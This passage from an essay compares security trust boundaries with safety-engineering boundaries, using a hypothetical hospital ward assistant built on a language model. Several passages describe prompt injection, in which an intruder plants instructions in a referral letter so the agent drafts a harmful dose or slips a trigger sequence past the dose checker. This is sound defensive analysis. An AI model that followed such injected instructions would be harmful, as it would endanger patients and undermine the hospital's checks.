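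Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to put debugging information in any other directory, but customers had good reasons to want it there. It could refuse file names in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might legitimately ask for one. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another. The code that wrote the debugging information was correct at first, and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its licence, although nobody had changed that code.

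Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists, which record who may use each file, don't solve the problem either. Suppose the company lets the compiler write to the statistics file but not to the billing file. The bills are now safe, but a customer can still destroy the statistics by naming the statistics file as the place for debugging information. In UT Austin's version, the compiler has to update the billing file itself, so the company can't take that permission away.

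Hardy blames the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them. The compiler could then try to open the billing file on the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and not all authority concerned files.

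Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file can't pass one on. The compiler has its own ticket for the statistics file and presents it only when it writes statistics. Because the ticket both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it, a customer can no longer get the compiler to write to one of the company's files just by naming it.

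Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system was built on capabilities, so he was not a neutral judge. His paper reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but it gives no measurements. His argument about the compiler does not depend on that claim, though it assumes that the compiler presents the right ticket each time.

Capabilities also don't control what data a program writes. A customer could still distort Tymshare's statistics by compiling thousands of odd programs. Biba's low-water mark would prevent this by lowering the compiler's level as soon as it read a customer's source code, but the compiler then couldn't record any statistics. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different. It also gives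 the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks, and relates that definition to rules about which data may influence which other data.

Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows injected instructions as a confused deputy. The intruder at the clinic can't submit a draft order to the ward, but the agent program can. Even if the dose checker verified beyond doubt that the draft came from the agent program, it would be no better protected than Tymshare's billing file.

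### By whom, for which property, against which failures?

Tymshare trusted its compiler to write statistics. The licence it granted for that purpose also made it unintentionally rely on the compiler to protect the bills from customers. Anyone who calls a component trusted should therefore be able to say who trusts it, for which property, and against which failures.

The ward trusts the dose checker to reject doses above the limit, whether a draft is too high by accident or because of an attack. The hospital trusts the national body for the integrity of those limits, which means trusting it not to make mistakes and not to be hacked.

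These questions are harder to answer for the language model. The hospital might reasonably trust it to copy a dose correctly from a letter a clinic wrote in good faith, but not from one to which an intruder has added instructions. The ward can't tell in advance which kind it has received.

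## The boundary between a system and its environment in safety analysis

A safety engineer studying the ward assistant can postpone the question of trust. The engineer first decides which parts to examine for hazards and which to treat as the environment, based mainly on what the hospital's designers can control.

The rule comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook. Older techniques mostly look for parts that could break and combine the probabilities of failure. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can come from broken parts or from parts that work as designed but interact dangerously, as on the Mars Polar Lander. In March 2025 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). It mentions uses in defence contracts, healthcare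 research and Google Maps, where engineers control data instead of a machine.

According to Leveson and Thomas, in comparisons with older techniques, STPA found all the causes they found and more, and took much less time and money. Leveson developed STPA, so she is not a neutral judge. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which presents a language-model tool for doing STPA, calls the method "labour-intensive" and treats this as the main obstacle to wider use.

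### What the designers can control

Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal. Different people can therefore see different systems in the same place. An airline sees an airport as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while a shopkeeper there sees shops and customers. The analyst chooses where to draw the boundary, and it need not follow a wall or a network cable.

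For engineering, they recommend including in the system the parts that its designers have some control over. Engineers do the analysis to change the design, and they can't design away something they have no control over.

This rule is also why STPA distinguishes losses from hazards. A loss is the harm that stakeholders refuse to accept, and a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to it if the environment is at its worst:

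hazard + worst-case environment → loss.

If a nuclear power plant near a town releases radioactive material and the wind carries it towards the town, people there may die. The plant's engineers can't control the wind, and they may have no say in where the town is, but they can control the release. The deaths are the loss, the release is the hazard, and the wind and the town are part of the environment. The release is still a hazard if the wind blows out to sea and nobody is hurt.

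Leveson and Thomas would keep the hazard in the analysis even if the wind rarely blew towards the town, because they distrust estimates of likelihood, particularly for new systems that contain a lot of software. One of their examples is an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Worst-case reasoning avoids this kind of mistake, but it doesn't show which hazard to deal with first, so stakeholders have to rank the losses.

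### How to write a hazard

A hazard has to meet three criteria. It must be a state of the whole system, so neither bad weather nor a failed brake is a hazard for an aircraft, though a failed brake can cause one. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be a state that the designers never want, which excludes "aircraft in flight" because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

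Leveson and Thomas write each hazard as the system, the unsafe condition and a link to the losses it can cause. For the ward assistant, the list might begin like this:

- L-1: A patient dies or is injured.
- L-2: Someone without permission obtains patient data.
- H-1: The hospital gives a patient a drug or dose that is wrong for the patient's condition [L-1].
- H-2: The hospital exposes patient data to someone without permission [L-2].

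"The language model misreads a letter" does not belong on this list of hazards, because it names one component and one cause. An analyst who started from it could easily overlook a nurse who types in the same wrong dose by hand. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard should define what unsafe means. They suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

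A safety constraint restates a hazard as a requirement to prevent it. For H-1, the constraint is that the hospital must not give a patient a drug or dose that is wrong for the patient's condition. A second constraint requires the hospital to detect the error and limit the harm if the first constraint is violated. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives both kinds of constraint for advanced AI. Safeguards must always match the abilities of the deployed model, and if they do not, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

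### The control structure

The next step is to draw the system as a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller is a person, program or organisation that issues commands to achieve a goal. Each command is a control action, and whatever it is meant to change is the controlled process. Feedback is information the controller receives about the state of that process. The controller uses feedback to maintain a process model, its internal picture of what is going on, and chooses the next control action based on that model.

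Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's brake control unit as an example. If the pilots arm it before landing, the unit brakes automatically after touchdown. Sensors report how fast the wheels are turning and whether they carry the aircraft's weight. The unit's process model records whether the aircraft is in the air, rolling or stopped. In the diagram, commands go down and feedback goes up. The pilots are above the unit because they can arm it or switch it off, and air traffic control is above the pilots.

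The analyst then asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. It can do so in four ways, a list that Leveson and Thomas describe as provably complete. The table applies these four ways to the brake unit and to the language model on the ward.

| How the control action is unsafe | Brake unit: apply the brakes | Language model: draft an order for apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | No braking after landing | No draft for a patient who needs the drug |
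| The controller provides it | Braking during a normal takeoff | A draft for 10 milligrams twice a day for a patient who needs 5 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | The draft arrives after the patient should have had the evening dose |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking stops while the aircraft is still too fast | The schedule keeps a patient with a blood clot on 10 milligrams after the first week |

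Each entry needs a context, because almost no command is dangerous in every situation. The context has to describe the patient's actual condition, not the controller's process model of it, because an error in that model is one of the causes the analyst looks for later.

Leveson and Thomas would keep the second entry for the language model even though a nurse can reject the draft. The nurse's review may not work in the worst case, and nobody would design the model to draft wrong doses just because a nurse might catch them.

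The last step is to work out why a controller would act this way. Suppose the brake unit does not brake on landing. Its anti-skid function may have made the measured wheel speed drop briefly to zero. The process model would then show a stopped aircraft, so the unit would send no command, even though the sensors and the unit are all working.

### People and software as fallible controllers

In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software's process model therefore still had the aircraft in the air, and the software did not allow the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft, to deploy. The pilots' process model of the software was also wrong, because they expected the reversers to deploy as usual. They quickly raised engine power to stop sooner,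 but this pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

This is why Leveson and Thomas put people inside the safety boundary and analyse them in the same way as software. An arrow in the control structure shows only that the design lets one controller send a command or receive feedback, not that anyone will obey the command or that the feedback will be accurate. Including a controller therefore doesn't imply trusting it. Leveson and Thomas note that disobedience can even prevent an accident, for example when pilots keep a flight safe by ignoring an instruction from air traffic control.

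The nurse, whom the data flow diagram treated as an outside party, is therefore a controller inside this boundary. The nurse's control action is to approve or reject a draft, and the process model is the nurse's understanding of the patient's condition. If the screen shows the dose but not the reason for the drug, a nurse who wrongly thinks the patient has a clot gets no feedback to correct that belief. Showing the reason is a better remedy than relying on nurses to be more careful, which would help only a little.

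In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar problems when they applied STPA to software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that warns clinicians about dangerous treatments. The controllers in their analysis included the clinicians, the warning software and the team that maintains its rules. In one scenario, a clinician types a patient's medication into the record as free text and assumes that the software will search it, but the software checks only formal entries, so no warning about a dangerous combination appears. In another, a serious warning looks the same as the trivial ones, so the clinician does not realize that it matters.

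A language model is one more controller in the diagram, but its process model is harder to examine. Engineers can look up whether the brake unit has recorded a landing, but they have no comparable entry for what a language model has concluded about a patient. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning (a form of learning from rewards), similarly says that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. The analyst can still list the drafts that the ward's model must not write, but it is harder to explain why the model might write them.

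### How much control is enough?

The control rule is inexact. Leveson and Thomas include in the system the parts over which designers have "some control", but they also write that the environment can contain things over which a designer has "only partial control", and it is hard to see how these differ.

The hospital has this kind of partial control over referral letters. It can't write them, but it can give the clinics a form with a field for the reason behind each dose, and return any letter where that field is blank. The rule is more useful when applied to decisions instead of objects. The hospital decides how to design the form and how to check it on arrival, so those decisions belong inside the boundary. The clerk's entries can stay outside because the hospital doesn't decide them.

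Shared control is a problem because the people in charge of one part may not know what the others are doing. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who engaged a mechanical lock to hold the bomb bay door open while working in its path. Meanwhile, people in the cockpit commanded the door to close. The lock held the door open but did not cancel the command. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the door closed and killed the worker. An analysis of only the cockpit or only the maintenance procedure could easily have missed this hazard.

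When controllers belong to different organisations, each organisation may draw a boundary that excludes the others, leaving nobody to analyse their interactions. Synensys and MIT's *FDA System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges End of Base Year Report* (2023) avoided this by studying the whole network through which American laboratories, clinicians and agencies exchange test results. The researchers interviewed fifty people from across the network. According to MIT's summary, oversight was fragmented, accountability for data exchanges was unclear, and organisations fixed problems locally without addressing the underlying causes.

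A supplier can also change what a component does without changing how it connects to the rest of the system. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a signal that tells other aircraft systems that the wing flaps are extended. If the flap controller's engineers start computing this signal from the position of the pilot's lever instead of the position of the flaps, the signal keeps its name and format but may report extended flaps when the flaps have not moved. Only the engineers who use the signal can judge whether that is dangerous, and they may not know about the change.

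At Veterans Affairs, about a third of the warning rules come from the company that supplies the record software. Thomas and colleagues found that the hospital system's team can't modify these rules and is sometimes several versions behind. The team fills the gaps with extra rules, which the supplier's next update can break. The hospital system decides when to install a rule and what to put around it, while the supplier decides how the rule works. Thomas and colleagues left the supplier out of their main focus and acknowledge that they limited the boundary to finish within the research contract. Analysts probably set many such boundaries to fit budgets and deadlines, whatever the handbook recommends.

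The ward's language model can be divided in the same way. The hospital chooses the model, writes its prompt, decides which tools it may call and can stop using it. Its behaviour on the ward therefore belongs inside the safety boundary, even though it runs on another company's computers. How the provider trains the model and when it releases a new version belong to the environment. The worst case includes an update that changes how the model reads letters but leaves its connection to the agent program the same. The hospital can't prevent such an update, but it can negotiate for notice, record which version wrote each draft and test a new version before using it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies a related hazard in its own tool, where two results are labelled with different model versions and no one notices.

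### Two safety boundaries for the ward assistant

The hospital still has to decide whether to include the outside clinics in the system. A narrow boundary contains what the hospital runs: the ward staff, the agent program, the language model as the ward uses it, the dose checker, the order system and the pharmacy. A wide boundary adds the clinics that send referral letters. The choice changes the hazards and the designers' duties but not the losses.

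| | Narrow boundary: clinics outside | Wide boundary: clinics inside |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The hospital | The hospital and its referring clinics |
| A letter with the wrong dose | A condition of the environment | A result of the system's own behaviour |
| Hazards | H-1 and H-2 | H-1 and H-2 for the whole network; H-3: the clinics and the hospital have different current doses on record for the same patient [L-1]; H-4: a referral goes to the wrong recipient or to nobody [L-1, L-2] |
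| Designers' duties | Keep patients safe even if letters are wrong | Also prevent wrong letters, and correct the clinic's records when one turns up |

Within the narrow boundary, a wrong letter is part of the environment, like the wind at the nuclear plant. The designers have to assume that the worst possible letter will arrive, whether a clerk or an intruder is responsible. Asking the clinics to be more careful does not satisfy the constraint, so the hospital needs its own way to discover that 10 milligrams is wrong for this patient.

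With the wide boundary, the clinic becomes a controller and sending a letter is one of its control actions. The analyst can ask why the clerk copied an old dose. Perhaps the clinic's software shows the 10 milligrams without indicating that it was only for the first week. The designers could make the software attach an end date to that dose, and the mistake would be less likely to reach any hospital.

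*Assuring safe interoperability of medical systems through Conformance Profiles* (Weber, 2023) draws this wider kind of boundary for electronic referrals. Its control structure includes the primary care giver, and its hazards include an incomplete or incorrect report and a wrong or missing recipient. One could object that, by the handbook's criteria, an incorrect report is a cause of a hazard and not a state of the whole system. H-3 avoids this objection because it describes a disagreement between the clinics' records and the hospital's.

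The wide boundary also includes a danger that the narrow one leaves out. Suppose the ward notices the wrong dose and gives the patient 5 milligrams instead. The hospital has avoided H-1, but the clinic's records still contain the old figure, and the clinic may prescribe from them after the patient goes home. The wide control structure makes it easy to see that the ward sends no feedback to the clinic.

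However, the hospital's designers can't order a clinic to change its software. The wide boundary fits the control rule only if the clinics take part in the analysis and accept duties. Otherwise the hospital may rely on improvements that nobody has agreed to make. A sensible hospital would start with the narrow boundary, since it can act on those results at once, and then invite the clinics to join the wider analysis. Even if they all agree, it should keep checking their letters, because a clinic's new software is another safeguard that may not work in the worst case.

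## How the two boundaries differ

The line between the outside clinics and the hospital is a trust boundary because the grounds for trust change there. If the hospital analyses only itself for hazards, the same line is also part of its safety boundary, because the hospital's designers can't change what the clinics do. Almost everywhere else on the ward, the two boundaries are in different places.

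| | Trust boundary | Safety boundary |
|---|---|---|
| What it separates | Parts with different privileges, security policies or grounds for trust | The system under analysis and its environment |
| Criterion | Trust: what one side may rely on the other for | Control: what the designers can change |
| How many there are | As many as there are changes of this kind | One per analysis |
| Would both sides draw it in the same place? | Usually | Often not |
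| What crosses it | Data, requests, credentials and software | Anything that can affect the system or do harm, including drugs and radiation |
| Assumption about the outside | Someone may send whatever serves their purpose | Conditions are as bad as they can be, whether or not anyone arranged them |
| Assumption about the inside | Components mostly do what others rely on them to do | Any component may act unsafely |

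The nurse's approval crosses a trust boundary that lies well inside the safety boundary. The pharmacy is an outside party in the assistant's data flow diagram, but it belongs inside the safety boundary because the hospital runs it and it could dispense the wrong drug. The patient does not appear in the data flow diagram because patients exchange no data with the software. In the hazard analysis, the patient is the part of the environment that the hospital must not harm, and a tablet crosses the safety boundary to reach them.

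Two organisations can usually agree on where a trust boundary runs. Hernan and colleagues define it as a boundary where "you don't trust what's on the other side", so the clinic and the hospital would draw the same line, each putting the other beyond it. Organisations are less likely to agree on a safety boundary, because each rightly draws it around what it can change. The national body that publishes the dose limits would put its own editors and software inside and every hospital outside, while the hospital would do the reverse.

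Putting a component inside the boundary also has nearly opposite effects in the two fields. Threat modelers focus mainly on what crosses a trust boundary and somewhat less on what stays within it. Safety engineers look inside their boundary for commands that could cause harm, and take the environment as given. If a hospital used one diagram for both purposes and moved the dose checker inside the boundary, its security engineers might examine the checker less closely just as its safety engineers started to examine it.

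### Trust without control

Trust and control can vary independently. The ward has an example of each combination, if "trusted" describes anything whose failure could let an order reach the pharmacy above the dose limit or without a nurse's approval. The table omits the language model because its place depends on how engineers choose to model it.

| | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the safety boundary | The dose checker | A free-text field in the patient record |
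| Outside the safety boundary | The national drug database | Referral letters |

The hospital relies on the dose checker and can change it. The hospital has just as much control over the free-text field, which the designers could shorten, replace with a menu or remove. But ward staff can type anything into the field, including sentences pasted from a clinic's letter, so no rule about orders should depend on what it contains. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook on computer security, applies integrity levels like Biba's inside a single machine, so that whatever users type can't affect the memory locations that determine which instruction the computer runs next.

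Referral letters are outside the hospital's control, but the designers know this and can plan for bad ones. The drug database needs more care, because the hospital relies on it but can't change it. If the national body publishes a limit of 100 milligrams where it meant 10, the dose checker will work as designed but let overdoses through on every ward. The hospital can't catch this mistake with the dose checker, because the checker compares doses with the database. SolarWinds' customers were in a similar position when they installed the company's updates.

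A national body probably makes far fewer mistakes than a busy clinic. But the designers expect bad letters, each of which endangers one patient, while they built the dose checker on the assumption that the limits are right.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, point out that engineers often leave assumptions about the environment implicit when they argue that a system is safe, and that these assumptions need to be explicit once attackers are considered. In one of their examples, someone evaluates one specimen of a device such as an infusion pump, but the hospital receives another, so the argument needs a separate claim that the supply chain delivers an equivalent device. For the drug database, a signature would support the hospital's claim that its download matches what the national body's experts approved, but the hospital would need other support for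 the claim that the experts were right.

The hospital can regain some control, because it decides when to install an update. It could compare each new version with the last and hold back any limit that has doubled until a pharmacist has reviewed it. This check would miss a limit that was wrong from the start, or one that an intruder raised a little at a time.

### Chance and choice

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts two imaginary computers. Anyone who writes reliable software has to cope with "Murphy's computer", where errors occur at random. Security engineers have to program what Ross Anderson and Roger Needham called "Satan's computer", where an opponent chooses the errors.

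Hernan and colleagues use a figure of one in a billion for the chance that a flaw appears at random. If a dose checker skipped its limit test whenever a draft contained one odd sequence of characters, and that sequence turned up by accident in one draft in a billion, a hospital that processes 200,000 drafts a year would expect this once in 5,000 years. But an intruder who knows the sequence can put it into a referral letter at any time, and the model may copy it into the draft. The one in a billion figure doesn't apply to that draft because it covers only sequences that appear by accident.

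In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin traces how a flaw becomes a means of attack. At first nobody knows about the flaw. Then someone learns that it exists, and later someone works out which state of the system triggers it. Until then, the chance of harm is the same as in ordinary use. It becomes enormously higher once someone has a way to bring that state about. After an attacker has planted the means inside the system, the chance of harm depends only on whether somebody is willing and able to use it. Ladkin argues that engineers can't assign a probability to this, since it might depend on whether the attacker has just argued with a lover. Ladkin instead proposes combining a measure of what attackers have available to them with the severity of the harm.

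In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2015) makes the more cautious claim that the likelihood of deliberate events is "both variable and hard to quantify". This seems easier to defend. A hospital choosing between a more secure letter system and an extra nurse has to guess how likely attacks are, but it shouldn't treat that guess like the failure rate of a disk.

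An attacker can also make a previously accurate failure rate wrong. Ladkin gives the example of a device that cuts off the electricity when current leaks, and that malfunctions about once a year. An intruder who gets in through the building's smart meter could reprogram the device to malfunction, and do it again the day after someone resets it, so that the yearly fault becomes a daily one. The hazard has not changed, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues expect security to change judgments about likelihood but not the list of hazards.

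Leveson and Thomas object to such calculations even when there is no attacker. To combine failure probabilities, analysts have to treat the failures as random events, but software and people don't fail randomly.

Claims about several safeguards working together suffer even more. Suppose the dose checker misses one dangerous dose in 100 and the nurse misses one in 20. If they fail independently, then

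P(both miss) = P(checker misses) × P(nurse misses) = 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000.

If they don't, the second factor has to be the chance that the nurse fails to catch a wrong dose that the checker has already missed. Wrong doses that get past the checker are within the limit, so they also tend to look plausible to a nurse. Even for honest mistakes, this chance could be well above one in 20. An intruder who keeps the dose within the limit and adds a convincing reason for it could bring both factors close to 1.

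Safeguards can also fail together by accident. The aircraft whose batteries malfunctioned in 2013 had a system of fans and valves to carry smoke away. Leveson and Thomas explain that the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves did not move.

An attacker can deliberately cause combinations of failures that would otherwise be bad luck. Langner (2017), who writes about the security of industrial plants, says safety analysts used to exclude simultaneous failures of several components because nobody had seen them happen. An attacker, however, would logically manipulate several components at once. Martyn Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, warns that an attacker might create "any desired pattern of unlikely events", and concludes that analysts can't keep assuming that such events are independent if an attack is credible.

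In December 2015, an attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off electricity to 80,000 customers. According to Netkachova and Bloomfield's *Security Informed Safety*, the intruders disconnected 30 substations, wrecked computers at several power companies, and disabled the phone systems with a denial-of-service attack. An analyst who treated the substation and phone failures as separate accidents would have considered it almost impossible for both to happen at once.

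Engineers who use Byzantine fault tolerance already design for malicious components. They run several copies of a program so that the overall result is right even if a few copies behave arbitrarily. Schneider explains why this is not enough against attackers. The methods are designed to produce correct and timely results and mostly don't address secrecy, which is harder to keep when there are more copies to steal from. They also rely on the copies failing separately, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Three identical dose checkers would protect the ward against a broken disk, but the odd sequence of characters would get past all three.

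Layers of protection are still worth having. In *Principles of Computer System Design*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) recommend redundant defences. These offer no guarantees, but they seem to work in practice because an attacker has to find a flaw in each one. The hospital should keep both the dose checker and the nurse, but it can't claim that only one attack in 2,000 will get past them.

### Could a worst-case environment replace trust boundaries?

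One could argue that a hazard analysis already covers attackers and that one boundary is enough, because safety engineers assume the worst environment, and a clever attacker is among the worst things a system can face. Leveson and Thomas define hazards without regard to their causes, which lends this argument some support. The malware Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected them against both malware and careless operators. Similarly, preparing for the worst possible referral letter covers both clerks' mistakes and intruders' attacks.

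This works in general only if attackers are in the environment, every loss they cause involves a hazardous state of the system, and the worst case does not change in response to the design.

Attackers are not always in the environment. Hernan and colleagues note that they may be insiders whose jobs require access to a database. Saltzer and Kaashoek consider such insiders difficult to defend against because their actions look legitimate. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) therefore treats whether a risk is malicious separately from where it originates.

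A single boundary is not enough when people inside the system may be hostile. Safety engineers already expect unsafe commands from insiders, but a common remedy is better feedback, and a warning that corrects a confused nurse won't stop one who wants to hurt the patient. Nor can the analyst assume the worst of everything inside, because no design can keep the patient safe if the nurse, the dose checker and the order system may all be hostile at once. The analyst has to exempt some of them by deciding whom or what to trust, and for what, and threat modelers record that decision as a trust boundary.

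The premise about hazardous states holds for many leaks. If an outsider opens a patient's record, the hospital is exposing patient data, which is hazard H-2. Saltzer and Kaashoek similarly describe a computer as a network of states, one of which is bad. Designers have to block every path to the bad state because an attacker needs only one. But *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows that the premise doesn't hold for some leaks.

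Suppose the hospital texts appointment reminders at 9:00, but sends them to patients of its HIV clinic at 9:05. The texts are otherwise identical. Anyone who knows the pattern can tell which patients attend the clinic without opening a record. The leak comes from the difference between what happens for one patient and another. Sending a text at 9:05 isn't wrong in itself, and it would reveal nothing if the hospital sent every reminder at that time.

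Clarkson and Schneider call one run of a system a trace, and represent a system by the set T of its possible traces. An ordinary requirement is a set P of acceptable traces. The system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so an engineer can judge each run separately. Access control is a requirement of this kind. Observational determinism, one of several definitions of secrecy, is not. It requires that

for all t and t′ in T, if t[0] ~ t′[0], then t ≈ t′.

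Here t[0] is the state in which the run t begins. The symbol ~ means that someone who sees only public information can't tell two starting states apart, and ≈ means the same for two whole runs. Two runs that differ only in which clinic the patient attends start out indistinguishable, but the reminders then arrive at different times, so the hospital violates the condition. Because the condition compares pairs of runs, nobody can test it by checking each run separately for a bad state. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

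A software update that only removes some of the things a program might do can't break an ordinary requirement, since every remaining run was already acceptable, but it can break secrecy. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret bit reveals it, even though the old version could have produced the same output.

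Safety engineers are familiar with such requirements. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also counts robustness as a hyperproperty, the guarantee that a disturbance won't push a system far from its expected course. Leveson and Thomas allow a hazard to be a "set of conditions" as well as a state, so an analyst could list as a hazard that outsiders can infer a diagnosis from the timing of messages. But to look for this hazard, the analyst has to know who is allowed to learn what. The line between public and secret information is a trust boundary, because the security policy changes there.

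The remaining premise concerns attackers who adapt. Reinforcing one side of a nuclear plant does not change the wind's direction, but an attacker may well look for the weaker side. Bishop notes that the list of possible equipment and power failures stays fairly constant, while people keep inventing new attacks on the same system. Schneider counts any means of violating a necessary design assumption as an attack. For example, if a program is correct only when certain tasks finish on time, an attacker can overload the computer to delay them.

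A safety measure can help an attacker. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that many rail systems and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which makes it relatively easy to shut them down on purpose. The ward would have this problem if the dose checker rejected every draft whenever it couldn't read the drug database. An intruder who blocked access to the database would then delay medication for every new patient.

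The premise still holds logically, because a design is safe in the worst case if no possible environment leads to a loss, including environments an attacker chooses after studying the design. But analysts can't examine every possible environment, so they list the conditions they can think of, and attackers make that list outdated. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that changing threats may greatly affect how long equipment can stay in use.

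Planning for the worst environment is therefore a good defence against outsiders who want to cause physical harm. To defend against insiders and protect secrets as well, the analyst has to distinguish levels of trust inside the system, which amounts to drawing trust boundaries.

### Could trust boundaries replace the safety boundary?

A security engineer might argue, conversely, that a safety boundary is unnecessary if the team draws a trust boundary around every component and checks everything that crosses, because each component will then receive only correct and authorised input. Better checks at more boundaries might have stopped the wrong apixaban dose.

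They would have been less useful in an incident that Leveson and Thomas describe. Some US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot, as a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had permission to fire, the command was genuine, and the software worked as its designers intended.

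On the ward, a patient could be harmed without anything going wrong with any message. Suppose a patient takes a drug that the kidneys clear. The assistant drafts the right dose at admission, the dose checker passes it and the nurse approves it. Three days later the patient's kidneys begin to fail, and the laboratory enters a correct test result in the patient record. But the assistant drafts orders only for new admissions, while everyone on the ward assumes that it also updates existing orders, so the patient keeps receiving a dose that is now too high.

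The patient is harmed because nobody wrote a necessary order. There is no attacker or change of privilege, and no false information has crossed a trust boundary. The security engineer could add a check that compares current orders with each new test result. This would be a good remedy, but the data flow diagram would give the team little reason to think of it, because the diagram doesn't include a patient whose condition can change. A safety engineer would start with the patient's injury and work back to the decisions that could have prevented it, all of which were within the hospital's control.

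## Methods that analyse safety and security together

The hospital needs both a hazard analysis and a threat model. But if two teams work separately, each may leave a problem to the other, and the safety team may never learn that an attacker can switch off one of its safeguards. Some researchers have therefore merged the two analyses, while others keep them separate and write down what the safety team may assume about security.

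### STPA-Sec

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended STPA to deliberate harm. The extended method, STPA-Sec, keeps the list of losses, the control structure and the search for unsafe control actions. It replaces hazards with vulnerabilities, meaning here states of the whole system that can lead to a loss, not flaws in a program. The analyst considers attackers only at the last step, when looking for deliberate as well as accidental reasons why a controller would issue a harmful command.

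On the ward, an STPA-Sec analyst would start with the draft order for 10 milligrams of apixaban and work back to the letter. The clerk's mistake and the intruder's change to the letter are two causes of the same false belief about the patient. Confirming the dose with the patient would catch either one.

The argument for leaving attackers until last is that designers control their own system but not its attackers. Any list of threats is incomplete and soon out of date, whereas the list of unacceptable losses is short. Removing one vulnerability can also stop several attacks, including some that nobody has thought of. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compare this approach to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

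But a hospital with limited resources needs to know where attackers are likely to strike. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on STPA don't rank the scenarios they produce, and suggest adding a separate scoring system. So the hospital can put off thinking about attackers only until it decides what to fix first.

### Data that controls nothing

If the model provider keeps a copy of every prompt, including the patient's details, the control structure has no arrow for that copy because it controls nothing on the ward. An analyst who checks each arrow may therefore never ask who can read the copy.

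Critics of STPA-Sec have found this kind of gap in practice. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) describes its use on a hybrid vehicle's battery management system. According to Yu and colleagues, that study found that STPA-Sec gives too little guidance on deliberate causes, has no place for data exchanges that aren't directly part of control, and covers confidentiality poorly. They add that analysts using the method examine a command such as "increase the water flow" but not the channel that carries it.

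Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, applied five threat modeling techniques to a three-metre model of an autonomous ship to see what each would add to their earlier STPA and STPA-Sec analyses. A data flow diagram revealed five more threats, mostly missing encryption between components. Misuse cases, which describe what a malicious user might do, revealed two. An attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into steps, and a business process diagram revealed one each, and a language for modeling social relationships revealed none.

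Their list of losses had included "loss of information" from the start, but listing a loss is evidently not enough if the diagram doesn't show where to look for its causes.

Torkildson and colleagues also conclude that doing the security analysis first reveals more safety risks, but their evidence for this is weaker. They report four communication links that need encryption, each of which could lead to an unsafe control action if an attacker compromised it. They found these on a second pass over a ship they already knew, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

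### One car key analysed twice

Yu and colleagues changed STPA-Sec so that it follows data instead of commands. The analyst divides each component into functions, such as encrypting a message or checking a signature, and connects the functions by the data passed between them. For each function, the analyst asks what happens if it doesn't run, if it runs under the wrong conditions, or if it takes too long. Any of these problems may come from the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the computing resources it uses or the links that carry its data.

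The paper applies both methods to a hypothetical Bluetooth key that lets a driver lock and unlock a car from a phone. Both analyses begin with the same three vulnerabilities: a stranger can control the doors unnoticed, the owner can't control them, and sensitive information leaks. The paper then works through one item from each analysis.

| | STPA-Sec | Data-flow version |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst examines | A control action: the phone registers at the server | A function: the phone encrypts data with the server's public key |
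| Insecure behaviours found | 2 | 4 |
| Loss scenarios found | 7 | 6 |
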